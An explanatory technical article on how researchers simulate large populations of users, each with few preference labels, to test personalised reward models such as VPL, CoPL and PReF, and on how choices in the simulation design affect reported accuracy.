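# Simulating many users with few preference labels each to test personalised reward models

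## What is being tested, and why with simulated users

A reward model is a program, usually a slightly modified language model, that gives an AI system's response a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer it. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), part of the training behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score well. A standard reward model gives a response the same score for everybody, while a personalised one also takes the user into account, so a terse answer can score high for one person and low for another.

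Testing a personalised reward model properly requires labels from many people, and enough from each person to check the model's predictions. A label here is one user's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Such data are scarce, so researchers use simulated users, whose labels come from a rule or another model, and test whether the reward model can infer each user's preferences. Some simulated populations have 10,000 users who give 8 or 16 labels each. How well a good score reflects learning of individual preferences depends on how the researchers built the population.

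### How a reward model learns from choices

The raw material is a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Nobody has to give a response a mark out of ten. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the popularity of comparisons down to their simplicity and to their fit with statistical models of choice. The usual model of choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

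p(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the formula gives exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is a 73% chance that a user picks a. Only the gap between the scores matters. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), who introduced a personalised reward model called VPL in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that scores of 100 and 50 fit a label exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. A score of 3 for one user therefore need not mean the same as a 3 for another.

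For each label, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the user picked a and 1.31 if the user picked b. Training adjusts the model in small steps to lower the total penalty over all labels, which widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses where the labels agree. In practice, a language model processes the prompt and the response, and an extra output layer turns its internal state at the last word-piece into the score.

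### One score for users who disagree

The formula contains a single r. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the underlying assumption, that one quality score accounts for everyone's choices, and lists differences between annotators among the ways real data violate it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives an interpretation in which the formula's probabilities include this disagreement. If an annotator is drawn at random from the population, the label is random because it depends on who is drawn, so a probability of 73% rather than 100% can reflect differences between annotators. This is a reasonable description of a crowd, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know about one of its members.

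*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of user A, who prefers a formal response to a casual one, and user B, who prefers the casual one. If a reward model shared by both users scores the formal response 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31 for A's label and 1.31 for B's, a total of 1.63. If the lead is 2 points, the total rises to 2.25. The total is lowest when the two scores are equal, with a penalty of 0.69 for each label and 1.39 for both. Training therefore pushes the scores together, and the model captures neither user's preference, though both preferences are clear.

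The personalised form repairs this by letting the score depend on the user u:

p(a preferred to b, given u) = exp(r(u, a)) / (exp(r(u, a)) + exp(r(u, b)))

Now the formal response can lead by 2 points for A and trail by 2 points for B, and the total penalty drops to 0.25. In an actual model, u is a user embedding, a vector of numbers that represents one user. The mathematics of training is otherwise unchanged, but training also requires a record of which labels came from the same person.

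The same averaging occurs in experiments. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) simulated 5,000 users who prefer short summaries and 5,000 who prefer long ones. It then trained a uniform model, a baseline reward model with no information about the user, on all their labels. The model predicted 49.6% of new choices correctly, about the same as chance. Poddar and colleagues also tested how a shared reward affects a robot's behaviour, using a simulated maze in which annotators wanted the robot to go to different goals. The robot trained on the shared reward settled on a wrong goal that suited none of them.

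When the split is unequal, the outcome is different and arguably worse. If eight users in ten prefer the formal response, the best shared score predicts an 80% chance of "formal". The formal response therefore gets the higher score, and the model is always right about eight users and wrong about two. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of an invented college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed to hear about it.

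Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, a shared Bradley–Terry score ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of users who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. This ranking can differ from the result of a majority vote. Suppose 60% of users rank three responses a, b, c in that order and 40% rank them b, c, a. Response a wins 60% of users against both b and c, so its average is 60%. Response b wins 40% against a and 100% against c, so its average is 70%. Response b therefore gets the top score, even though a majority prefers a to each of the others. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a standing feature of RLHF-style training, in which choosing a training objective also means choosing a voting rule. A personalised reward model, if it works, does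 not need to combine different users' preferences into a single ranking.

### Learning from a handful of labels

If every user supplied thousands of labels, a developer could in principle personalise easily by training a separate reward model for each user, but real users supply few. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per participant in PRISM, a collection of real people's feedback on chatbots. Poddar and colleagues imagine a deployed chatbot that asks a new user between two and eight survey questions.

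Eight choices between two responses can come out in only 256 ways, which is far too little information to set the roughly two billion parameters of a small reward model. A model that tried to learn one person's taste from scratch would mostly memorise the pairs it had seen. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) argue in *PersonalLLM* that this approach is also impractical, because no company can gather enough data from every user or keep a separate copy of the model for each.

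The missing information has to come from other people. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have had the same problem for decades, because most customers have tried only a tiny part of the catalogue. The standard solution, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who made similar choices in the past will continue to do so. Choi and colleagues apply this idea to preference labels with an example of three users who share the same taste. The first user labels the pairs (a, b) and (c, d), the second labels (c, d) and (e, f), and the third labels (e, f) and (g, h). The first and third users have no pair in common, so they can't be compared directly. But each agrees with the second user on a shared pair, so a model can infer that the first user would probably make the same choice as the third between g and h.

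Zollo and colleagues stress that the analogy with films has a limit. A film catalogue is a fixed list, whereas a chatbot can produce any text, so the next response that needs a score will probably be one that no user has labelled. The model therefore has to learn both which users resemble each other and what they like about the text. In their first attempt at borrowing from similar users, they looked up the 20 most similar of 10,000 earlier simulated users for each of 1,000 new ones, and showed a chatbot some of those users' preferred responses as examples. With their best measure of similarity, this did slightly better than showing the new user's own, largely irrelevant history.

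### Why researchers simulate the users

The simplest reason to simulate users is that real preference data is scarce. Poddar and colleagues had to make their own data because realistic preferences from diverse users did not exist at scale, which they name as a key limitation of their work. Zollo and colleagues call feedback from a broad sample of people the gold standard, but argue that nobody can go back to such a sample each time they change a method. The shortage continued in October 2026, when *PerSPL* appeared. *PerSPL* sorts existing personalised reward models by how their designs cope with too few labels per user, and proposes to supplement those labels by having a model guess more.

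Simulated users would also be useful if real data were plentiful, mainly because the researcher wrote their preferences and so knows them exactly. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) replaced text with numbers between −10 and 10, used a curve with two humps to define how much an artificial annotator liked each number, and generated 32,768 comparisons from it. A small neural network trained only on the comparisons reproduced the curve. With a human annotator, the result could only be checked against more labels, some of them careless. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) runs a synthetic experiment alongside one on human data because the synthetic one allows an exact check against the known reward.

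A method that borrows information across users also needs many users, and simulating ten thousand takes little more than computing time. Simulation also lets the researcher change one condition while holding the rest fixed. Poddar and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels that VPL uses to infer a new user's taste. With a quarter of them wrong, VPL still predicted choices better than the shared model. With half of them wrong, the labels carry no information, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of the shared model, as expected. Choi and colleagues kept the population at 10,000 and moved the balance between two opposed groups from 1:9 to 9:1, which no one could do with a real population of users.

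Zollo and colleagues say that their simulated users are not a high-fidelity picture of human behaviour. They compare their dataset to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that includes telling apart 120 breeds of dog. They argue that hardly anyone needs a program to do this, but methods that got better at it also got better at useful tasks. The analogy doesn't show that the same is true of simulated preferences, which has to be tested empirically.

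### The parts of a simulation

For each test, the researcher chooses a preference rule, the procedure that decides which response a simulated user prefers. One of the simplest is "choose the shorter summary". Simulated users who share a rule form a preference group. Users label response pairs from a fixed set, the pair pool, which Choi and colleagues call the survey set. The researcher also decides how many labels each user gives. In the fixed-count setting every user gives the same number, and in the variable-count setting each user's number is random around a set average.

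The last component is the test split, the pairs held back for scoring. Choi and colleagues take these from outside the pair pool, so a model cannot succeed by memorising users' choices. They test predictions for two kinds of user. Seen users are those whose labels went into training, and each has 10 test pairs, giving 100,000 predictions across the whole population. The 100 unseen users provide labels only after training, 8 or 16 each, and have 50 test pairs each, giving 5,000 predictions.

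Poddar and colleagues, at the University of Washington, published VPL in 2024 and tested it on simulated robots and on text. For the text tests they built UltraFeedback-P, in which simulated users judge responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. One version had two users and the other had four. Each user was in effect a type of person, and the model inferred the type from a few sampled labels. Zollo and colleagues, at Columbia University, released PersonalLLM the same year. They blended the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions, so they could create as many distinct users as they wanted.

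CoPL, which Choi and colleagues at the Korean university POSTECH presented in November 2025, is both a personalised reward model and a set of test conditions. The tests reuse the populations of both earlier papers and the short-or-long summaries, recast as 10,000 users with 8 or 16 labels each. VPL's text tests measured whether a model could tell a few types of user apart. In CoPL's tests, the evidence about each type is spread across thousands of users with few labels each, and the model isn't told which users belong together. Later work keeps the general approach but not the scale. Lee and colleagues still test on PersonalLLM's users, and *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), which cites CoPL as a precedent for its simulated users, adapts its model to only five of them, with 50 labelled examples each.

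## How a simulated user is given preferences

The simulated users in these tests get their preferences in three main ways. Some judge every response by one attribute, such as its length. Others add up the scores of several reward models, weighted differently for each user. For a third group, a language model reads a description of each user and chooses on that user's behalf. These methods differ in how many distinct tastes they can produce and in whether the researcher knows exactly what each user wants.

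### One attribute at a time

The TL;DR dataset, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, contains Reddit posts, summaries of them, and human annotators' choices between pairs of summaries. Following earlier work, Choi and colleagues discard the human choices and define two preference groups by length alone, one preferring the shorter summary in each pair and the other the longer. The annotators still have some influence on the test, because the pool of 19,824 pairs contains only pairs that the ten most active annotators labelled. Since the two groups have opposite preferences, a single label is in principle enough to identify a user's group, as long as the summaries differ in length.

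In UltraFeedback-P, simulated users' preferences depend on judgements of quality rather than length. Poddar and colleagues built the dataset from UltraFeedback, a 2023 collection of chatbot responses that OpenAI's GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user follows only one of these four scores. The two-user version has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and the four-user version has one user for each attribute. Choi and colleagues turned each user into a preference group, with 5,000 members per group in the two-user version and 2,500 in the four-user version.

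Suppose GPT-4 rated response A at 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and response B at 4 for helpfulness and 5 for honesty. A user who judges only by honesty picks B, while one who judges only by helpfulness picks A, although B is almost as helpful and far more honest. Few people would judge like this, but the rule lets anyone look up why a user made a choice.

A "helpfulness user" prefers whichever response GPT-4 rated as more helpful. If GPT-4 misjudged a response, every user in the group repeats the mistake. The reward model has to predict GPT-4's ratings from the text, and some ratings are harder to predict than others. Choi and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the four groups on that group's labels for every pair in the pool. These models predicted 68% of new choices for the helpfulness group but only 58% for the honesty group, where guessing would get 50%. Choi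 and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to their language models, which may be too small to pick up subtle differences between responses. Inconsistent ratings from GPT-4 would also lower accuracy, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Attributes can be ranked instead of scored. For a small invented dataset called Pets, Poddar and colleagues gave each of two simulated users a ranking of cats, dogs, birds and rabbits. The users share a favourite and a least favourite but rank the middle two animals in opposite orders, so they disagree about only one of the six possible pairs.

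In *PAFO*, which presents a method meant to better serve users with uncommon preferences, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 users who each prefer one of five styles: business, academic, entertainment, literary or plain. GPT models wrote the responses in these styles, so the rule that assigns preferences only has to check each response's style. For a prompt about what a successful job hunt needs, a user with the literary preference prefers an answer in rhyming verse to a numbered list in the voice of an experienced researcher. Each pair has one response in the user's preferred style and one in a style picked at random from the other four, so the rule never has to rank two styles the user doesn't prefer.

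More users don't bring more variety under rules like these. Ten thousand users who follow four scores still have only four tastes between them.

### Weighted mixtures of reward models

Zollo and colleagues wanted a large population of simulated users whose preferences couldn't be explained by a simple attribute such as length. They started with ten reward models published by other developers. They expected these models to agree on whether an answer was good or bad, but to rank good answers differently. They therefore collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts from strong chatbots of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Every reward model scored every response, giving 80 stored scores per prompt.

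Each simulated user has ten weights, w1 to w10, which are never negative and add up to 1. The user's score for response a is

R(a) = w1 × RM1(a) + w2 × RM2(a) + … + w10 × RM10(a)

where RM1(a) is the first reward model's score for a, and so on. The user prefers the response with the higher total. Because the reward models' scores are already on file, each new user costs only ten random numbers and some arithmetic.

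An example with two reward models shows how a change of weights can reverse a label:

| | Response a | Response b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from reward model 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | |
| Score from reward model 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | |
| Total for user P (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | 1.55 | 1.24 | a |
| Total for user Q (weights 0.3 and 0.7) | 0.95 | 1.56 | b |

Reward model 1 scores response a 1.0 higher than response b, and reward model 2 scores it 1.3 lower. These differences cancel out when the weight on reward model 1 is about 0.57. Every user with more weight than that on reward model 1 picks a, and every user with less picks b, so the label shows only whether a user's weight is above or below 0.57. Users with weights of 0.6 and 0.95 give the same label here, and telling them apart requires a pair whose scores cancel out at a weight between those two.

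Zollo and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. It has a concentration parameter, α (alpha), which controls how evenly the shares tend to fall. When all ten weights have the same α, the probability density of a particular set of weights is proportional to

w1^(α−1) × w2^(α−1) × … × w10^(α−1)

If α is 1, the exponents are all zero and every mixture is equally likely. If α is well below 1, the exponents are negative and the density rises as any weight approaches zero, so most users have nearly all their weight on one or two reward models. If α is well above 1, weights near zero are rare and every user's mixture is close to even. The average weight is 0.1 for any α, and the standard deviation is √(0.09 / (10α + 1)). When α is 10, the standard deviation is 0.03 and all users have much the same taste. At the α of 0.05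 that Zollo and colleagues use in their main experiments, it is 0.24.

In populations simulated with α values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, users agreed with one another more as α rose. At 0.01, they clustered tightly around the original reward models, so the population was close to ten discrete types.

The formula adds up scores from models that developers trained separately, so the scores may not have the same spread. Neither Zollo and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues describe rescaling them. Adding a constant to one model's scores would not change a user's choice, because only the gap between two responses counts, but a difference in spread can change it. Suppose the scores of reward model 2 in the example were five times as large, so that b leads by 6.5 rather than 1.3. The tipping point then moves from 0.57 to 0.87, and user P, who has 70% of the weight on reward model 1, switches to b.

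Without rescaling, a reward model with widely spread scores has more influence than its average weight suggests, and users' choices may be more alike than their weights are. The problem is smaller at low concentrations, where one weight is often so close to 1 that the others have little effect. The labels are still correct because each user follows a definite rule, but a researcher can't read a user's taste directly off the weights, or use the distance between two users' weights to measure how differently they would choose. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation would remove most of the problem.

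One of the ten reward models, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, is also an odd choice. Its name identifies it as a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses so that a chatbot can learn to avoid them. The formula gives it a positive weight like the rest, and the PersonalLLM paper doesn't mention reversing the sign of its scores. If the sign wasn't reversed, users with most of their weight on this model prefer whichever response it rates as more harmful. That response may not be harmful in the ordinary sense, since the responses come from mainstream chatbots, but these users would still disagree with the others for a reason that has little to do with taste. Two developers made six of the other nine models, and models from the same developer may well be similar, so the ten could represent fewer than ten distinct tastes.

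To save computing time, Choi and colleagues reduced PersonalLLM to three responses per prompt and four reward models. They drew the weights of their 10,000 users with an α of 0.1. They removed pairs in which one response scored lower on all four reward models, since no user could prefer it, which left 14,435 pairs. They list the number of preference groups as infinite because every user has different weights.

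Zhao and colleagues kept all ten reward models and all eight responses but simulated only 100 users. They set α to 0.001, which puts almost all of a user's weight on a single reward model, so that the population would include some very unusual users. Each label compares the user's highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

### Language models that play the user

A researcher can also describe a user in plain English and have a language model make that user's choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* to test PReF, a personalised reward model that represents each user with a few weights. They listed seven pairs of opposite traits: verbose or concise, formal or informal, humorous or serious, engaging or unengaging, polite or rude, enthusiastic or demure, and confident or uncertain. Each user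 has two traits from different pairs. There are 21 ways to choose two pairs and four ways to take one trait from each, which makes 84 users.

GPT-4o made each simulated user's choices. Its instructions described it as a helpful judge that preferred, for instance, concise and humorous responses. It then received a prompt and two responses and had to select the one that best matched the prompt, with a note that the choice could be subjective. All 84 users labelled the same 100 pairs. GPT-4o also wrote the responses, with instructions to give them contrasting traits, so one might be long and formal and the other engaging and confident.

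In a mixture, the weights determine in advance how every conflict between reward models is resolved. PReF's simulation doesn't specify which response a user who likes concise, humorous responses would prefer when the funnier one is also longer, so GPT-4o has to choose case by case. Some pairs may not involve either of the user's traits. For these, GPT-4o presumably applies its general standard for a good answer, which all 84 users would share because GPT-4o plays all of them.

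The traits seem to affect the labels. After training PReF on the labels, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the main dimensions along which the learned scores varied. They gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each dimension and asked it to name the difference. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to two of the original trait pairs.

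Shenfeld and colleagues built their second population from the profiles of about 1,500 real people who took part in PRISM. A profile lists a participant's age, education, country and use of chatbots, and includes their own description of their values. One participant, a woman aged 18 to 24 who was born in Hong Kong and lives in Canada, wants concise, straightforward feedback that doesn't make bad news sound good. GPT-4o received a profile with each pair of responses and had to pick the one that user would prefer, regardless of which was better in general. This instruction is more explicit than the one for the 84 invented users, so GPT-4o's own preferences should affect the choice less.

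PRISM contains choices made by real people, but different people's choices rarely concern the same prompts, and PReF needs several users' labels for each pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o guess how 50 randomly chosen PRISM participants would label each pair, which produced about 110,000 labels.

Role-play also takes more computation than combining reward model scores. Simulating 10,000 users with 16 labels each would take at least 160,000 requests to a language model, while a mixture of reward models requires no requests once the responses have been scored.

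### How much the simulated users disagree

Personalisation is only useful if users make different choices, so Zollo and colleagues measured disagreement in populations of 1,000 mixture users. For each of 1,000 test prompts, every user voted for the response with the highest total score for that user. As a baseline, they used persona prompting, in which a model judges responses on behalf of a described person. They drew 500 descriptions at random from PersonaHub, a large public collection of invented people.

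The most popular response won a majority of votes on about half of the prompts among the mixture users and on nearly 90% among the personas. The mixture users voted for at least five of the eight responses on roughly 60% of prompts, compared with roughly 30% for the personas. The mixture users also spread their votes fairly widely across the eight chatbots, while the personas strongly favoured four of them.

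Zollo and colleagues conclude that persona prompting produces much more uniform preferences than their own method. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they prompted a reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, to score the responses with respect to each persona, rather than asking a chatbot to play the personas. Developers train such models to score the general quality of a response, so a description of the reader may have little effect on the scores. A chatbot explicitly told to choose for a particular person, like GPT-4o in PReF's simulations, might vary its choices more.

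The two populations also differ in how many reward models they draw on. The persona users are 500 variations on a single model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which is also one of the ten behind the mixtures. Mixture users can differ from each other as much as those ten models do. The count of responses with at least one vote also favours the larger population, because 1,000 users have more chances than 500 to supply that vote. The share of prompts with a majority winner doesn't have this bias, so it is the better evidence of the two.

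Users who chose at random would also disagree, splitting their votes almost evenly between the eight responses with none winning a majority, so it matters what the simulated users disagreed about. Zollo and colleagues fitted a small statistical model for each of 1,000 mixture users to separate the user's most preferred responses from the least preferred, using features such as formality, emotional tone, length and bullet points. Users tended to like educational content and dislike very formal writing, though to different degrees, and they had no uniform preference about length or lists. They disagreed more on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts that began with "who", "when" or "where". Random choices would not produce these patterns, but the patterns may not match those of real people.

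Votes for a favourite can also overstate how often two users would label a pair differently. Two users may have different favourites among eight responses and still agree that both are better than the worst response. In Zhao and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, each label compares a user's favourite with the same user's least favourite. A uniform model predicted 83% of these choices, so the users must have agreed about most of the pairs, even though nearly every user followed a single reward model.

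The exceptions were the 15 users whose labels agreed least with those of the rest of the population. The uniform model predicted 57% of their choices, compared with 88% for the other 85 users. Zhao and colleagues don't report which reward models the 15 followed. With ten equally likely reward models, about ten of the 100 users would have most of their weight on the cost model, so that model could account for some of the 15.

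### Noise in the labels

A person who compares the same two responses twice may choose differently the second time, especially if the responses are almost equally good. Most simulated users are consistent. A user in the "short" group always picks the shorter summary, an honesty user the response with the higher honesty score, and a mixture user the response with the higher total. GPT-4's rating errors in UltraFeedback don't make these users inconsistent, because the stored scores never change. Many reward models give slightly different scores depending on how many responses they process at once, so Zollo and colleagues had them process one response at a time to keep the scores stable, and tested whether the scores were reproducible.

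The Bradley–Terry formula, which the tested reward models use, assumes that choices are noisy. User P in the worked example has totals of 1.55 for response a and 1.24 for response b. Under the formula, this gap of 0.31 gives a 58% chance of choosing a, but P chooses it every time, so small and large gaps produce the same label. If the labels were noisy, a model could estimate the size of a gap from the share of similar users who chose each response. Because they are perfectly consistent, the training penalty keeps falling as the predicted gap widens, and a model can learn which response a user prefers without learning how strongly.

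Role-played users are less consistent. Language models that compare two responses can favour one position over the other, so Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders and averaged its answers. If GPT-4o picks the response shown first both times, it has chosen each response once, and the label becomes 0.5. In training, this label pulls the two responses' scores together, as though the user had no preference. This method can't detect a mistake that GPT-4o makes in both orders, such as a wrong idea of what a demure response looks like. No formula defines the user's true preference, so there is no way to measure how many labels are wrong.

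A researcher who wants a known amount of noise has to add it. Poddar and colleagues flipped a share of the labels that VPL used to infer a user's taste. But random flips are as likely in an obvious choice as in a close one, and people probably don't make mistakes that way. For mixture users, a more natural method would be to draw each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, using the user's two totals as the scores. Labels would then be unreliable for close choices and almost certain for clear ones. But the scale of the reward models' scores would matter even more than it does already. If all the scores in the example were ten times larger, user P's chance of choosing response a would rise from 58% to 96%.

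## Which response pairs the users label

A label tells us something about a user only if a different user might have chosen the other response. An agreed pair is one that every preference group would label the same way, so its label doesn't help identify the user's group. A contested pair is one that some groups would label differently. Choi and colleagues call agreed pairs common and contested pairs controversial.

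Contested pairs also vary in how much they reveal about a user's group. With two equally large groups, one label on a contested pair identifies the user's group, which is 1 bit of information. Identifying one of four equal groups takes 2 bits. A pair that splits the four groups two against two gives 1 bit, because the label rules out half of them. A pair on which one group disagrees with the other three gives only 0.81 bits on average, because three users in four give the majority answer, which rules out only one group.

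How much the labels reveal depends on whether researchers filter out pairs that users agree on, and on the size of the pair pool, which determines how often different users label the same pair. Poddar et al. and Choi et al. made different choices on both, and got very different results from what looks like the same dataset.

### Filtering out agreed pairs

Poddar and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as containing 64,000 pairs of responses. For the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, they removed the pairs on which the helpfulness user and the honesty user agreed, and those that left the users undecided, which left about 4,000 pairs. They wanted a test that a reward model could pass only by fitting opposed preferences. They also wanted some information in every label in a user's context, the small set of labels from which VPL infers that user's preferences.

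The filter for the four-user version is weaker. It removes pairs on which all four users agree, and then each user's own ties, which leaves about 7,500 pairs per user. Suppose GPT-4 rated response A above response B for helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, but below it for truthfulness. The four-user version keeps this pair because the truthfulness user disagrees, although the pair can't help tell the other three users apart. In the two-user version, both users agree on the pair, so the filter removes it.

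The Pets dataset shows how much such a filter can change a score. Its two users disagree only about cats and dogs, and Poddar and colleagues tested one version with all six pairings of animals and another with only the contested pairing. The uniform model predicted 95% of choices correctly in the full version and 63% in the contested one. It scored above 50% on the contested pairing because more of the labels came from one user, so it could predict that user's preference for both users. VPL scored 100% on both versions. Its context labels always compared cats with dogs, even in the full version, so every label identified the user.

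Filtering this way requires knowing how each group would label every pair. That is easy with simulated users, but a developer with real users would have to collect the labels first. The filter also makes personalisation look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. If only one pair in sixteen divides the helpfulness user from the honesty user, a large advantage on those pairs becomes small when averaged over all the comparisons they might make.

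### Two sets of results on UltraFeedback-P

Choi and colleagues tested VPL on their own version of UltraFeedback-P. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly. The figures from Poddar's team are for GPT-2 as the base language model. Those from Choi's team are for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with seen users in the fixed-count setting.

| | Uniform model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
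| Two preferences, Poddar and colleagues | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Two preferences, Choi and colleagues | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Four preferences, Poddar and colleagues | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| Four preferences, Choi and colleagues | 56.2 | 56.0 |

The uniform model's score changes in the two-preference setting mainly because of the filter. Poddar and colleagues' published code generates the two-user and four-user versions separately, but Choi and colleagues built both of their settings from the four-user data. Their two-preference setting therefore still contains pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty groups agree but one of the absent groups would disagree.

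When the two groups are the same size, a uniform model can't score above 50% on contested pairs, but it can be right for both groups on agreed pairs. The uniform model that Choi's team trained got about 75% of agreed pairs and half of contested pairs right, so its overall score of 61.8% implies that roughly 48% of the test pairs were agreed. A model can therefore score 61.8% without having learned anything about how users differ.

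The fall in VPL's score needs another explanation. Both teams used the four-user data for the four-preference setting, and there too VPL's lead over the uniform model shrank from 8 points to nothing. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, VPL scored 49.5% on the Reddit summaries. Pairs that users agree on can't explain that result, because the two groups in that data have opposite preferences.

The two papers used different base models, but model size doesn't seem to be the cause. GPT-2 is smaller than either of the Gemma models that Choi's team used. Poddar's team also ran VPL on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got 76.4% in the two-user version, while Choi's team got 62.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma. The number of users and the number of labels per user differed far more. In the original test, each of the two users labelled about 4,000 pairs, so VPL could draw on thousands of examples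 of one person's taste. In the later test, each of 10,000 users had one of the same two tastes and labelled 8 pairs.

The context labels also came from different places. Poddar's team took them from a small pool that every user shared, and Choi's team took them from the thousands of pairs in their dataset. Neither paper reports a comparison that changes only the pool and keeps the base model and population fixed, so we can't tell from the two VPL scores how much of the drop each difference caused.

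### Small and large pair pools

Poddar and colleagues give VPL a context of eight labels for each pair it has to predict in the two-user version, and two to eight in the four-user version. They sample these labels from 100 pairs in the GPT-2 experiments and from 16 in the Llama 2 experiments. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes extra training at the time of use to personalise a reward model, and it uses the same design. It reserves 100 pairs as a shared pool for UltraFeedback-P and PersonalLLM and samples four of them as context for each prediction.

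Because the survey pool is so small, each pair recurs many times in training. The two-user version has about 8,000 labels to predict, each with eight context labels, so each of the 100 survey pairs appears about 640 times in one pass through the data. With 16 survey pairs, each appears about 4,000 times. Every pair in this version is contested, so VPL could identify a user by memorising which response in each pair the honesty user prefers. It would still have to learn what makes a response honest to predict choices between new responses.

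In the first version of their paper, Choi and colleagues object that VPL has to assess all users within a limited set of questions, and argue that a broader range of pairs is closer to real use. Their users label random pairs from pools of 25,993 for UltraFeedback-P, 19,824 for the summaries and 14,435 for PersonalLLM. In the two-group setting, each UltraFeedback-P pair receives about three labels in total. A model therefore has little chance to memorise what a label on a given pair implies, and must infer it from the text of the responses or from links between users.

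VPL can still beat the uniform model when the pool is large, however. On PersonalLLM it predicted 70.8% of choices, compared with 62.9% for the uniform model, although its context pairs came from a pool of more than 14,000. Users there gave 16 labels each, and a mixture of reward model scores may be easier to recognise from text than GPT-4's ratings of honesty.

Neither paper explains why the UltraFeedback pool has 25,993 pairs. Poddar and colleagues report 7,500 pairs per user for the four-user version, which could amount to anything between 7,500 and 30,000 different pairs, depending on how many the users have in common. A pool of 25,993, with further pairs held back for testing, would mean that the four users had very few in common. If the pool lists some pairs more than once, users overlap more than its size suggests.

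### How often two users label the same pair

A response pair that two users both labelled is the most direct evidence of whether they are similar. Choi and colleagues don't report how often users share a pair, but it can be estimated from the size of the pool. In their two-group UltraFeedback setting, 10,000 users with 8 labels each give 80,000 labels over 25,993 pairs, or about 3.1 labels per pair. Each of a user's 8 pairs therefore has labels from about three other users, so the user shares a pair with roughly 25 others.

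In general, if U users each label n random pairs from a pool of R, and R is large, the number of others with whom a user shares a pair is about

(U − 1) × n² / R

Doubling the number of labels per user quadruples the overlap, because each user labels twice as many pairs and each pair has twice as many labels, while doubling the pool halves it. The table shows the overlap for the settings in the CoPL tests and, for comparison, for a pool of 100. It assumes that all 10,000 users give the same number of labels.

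| Setting | Pairs in pool | Labels per user | Labels per pair | Others who share a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-P, two groups | 25,993 | 8 | 3.1 | 25 |
| Summaries | 19,824 | 8 | 4.0 | 32 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four groups | 25,993 | 16 | 6.2 | 98 |
| PersonalLLM | 14,435 | 16 | 11.1 | 176 |
| Pool of 100 | 100 | 8 | 800 | about 5,000 |

An overlap of 25 users in 10,000 is only 0.25%, and some of it is useless because two users who share an agreed pair give the same answer whether or not they belong to the same group. If the pool contains the same share of agreed pairs as the test set, only about 13 of the 25 shared pairs can show whether two users have the same taste. On the summaries, nearly all 32 shared pairs can do so. This is one reason the summaries are a much easier test of finding similar users than the two-group UltraFeedback setting.

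Indirect links make up for much of this. If each of those 25 users shares a pair with 25 more, a user can reach about 600 others in two steps and most of the population in three. CoPL uses these indirect links by passing information along shared responses.

An experiment with different population sizes suggests that accuracy falls when the overlap drops below some point. Choi and colleagues trained CoPL on UltraFeedback-P with 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 users and the usual number of labels each. Accuracy was similar for the three larger populations but lower with 5,000 users, and it recovered when those users gave twice as many labels. In the two-group setting, halving the population reduces the overlap from 25 users to 12, and doubling the labels per user then raises it to 49. But halving the population also halves the training data, so the experiment can't show whether the overlap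 or the total number of labels explains the result. Choi and colleagues attribute it to the total number of labels.

Two different pairs can also share one response. If one user compares responses a and b and another compares a and c, they have no pair in common, but both have judged a, and CoPL links users to individual responses rather than to pairs. In the reduced version of PersonalLLM, each prompt has three responses and therefore three possible pairs, any two of which share a response. The pool has 14,435 pairs from at most 10,402 prompts, so some prompts must contribute more than one pair. If a pool contained all three pairs for every prompt, counting shared responses would roughly triple the number of links.

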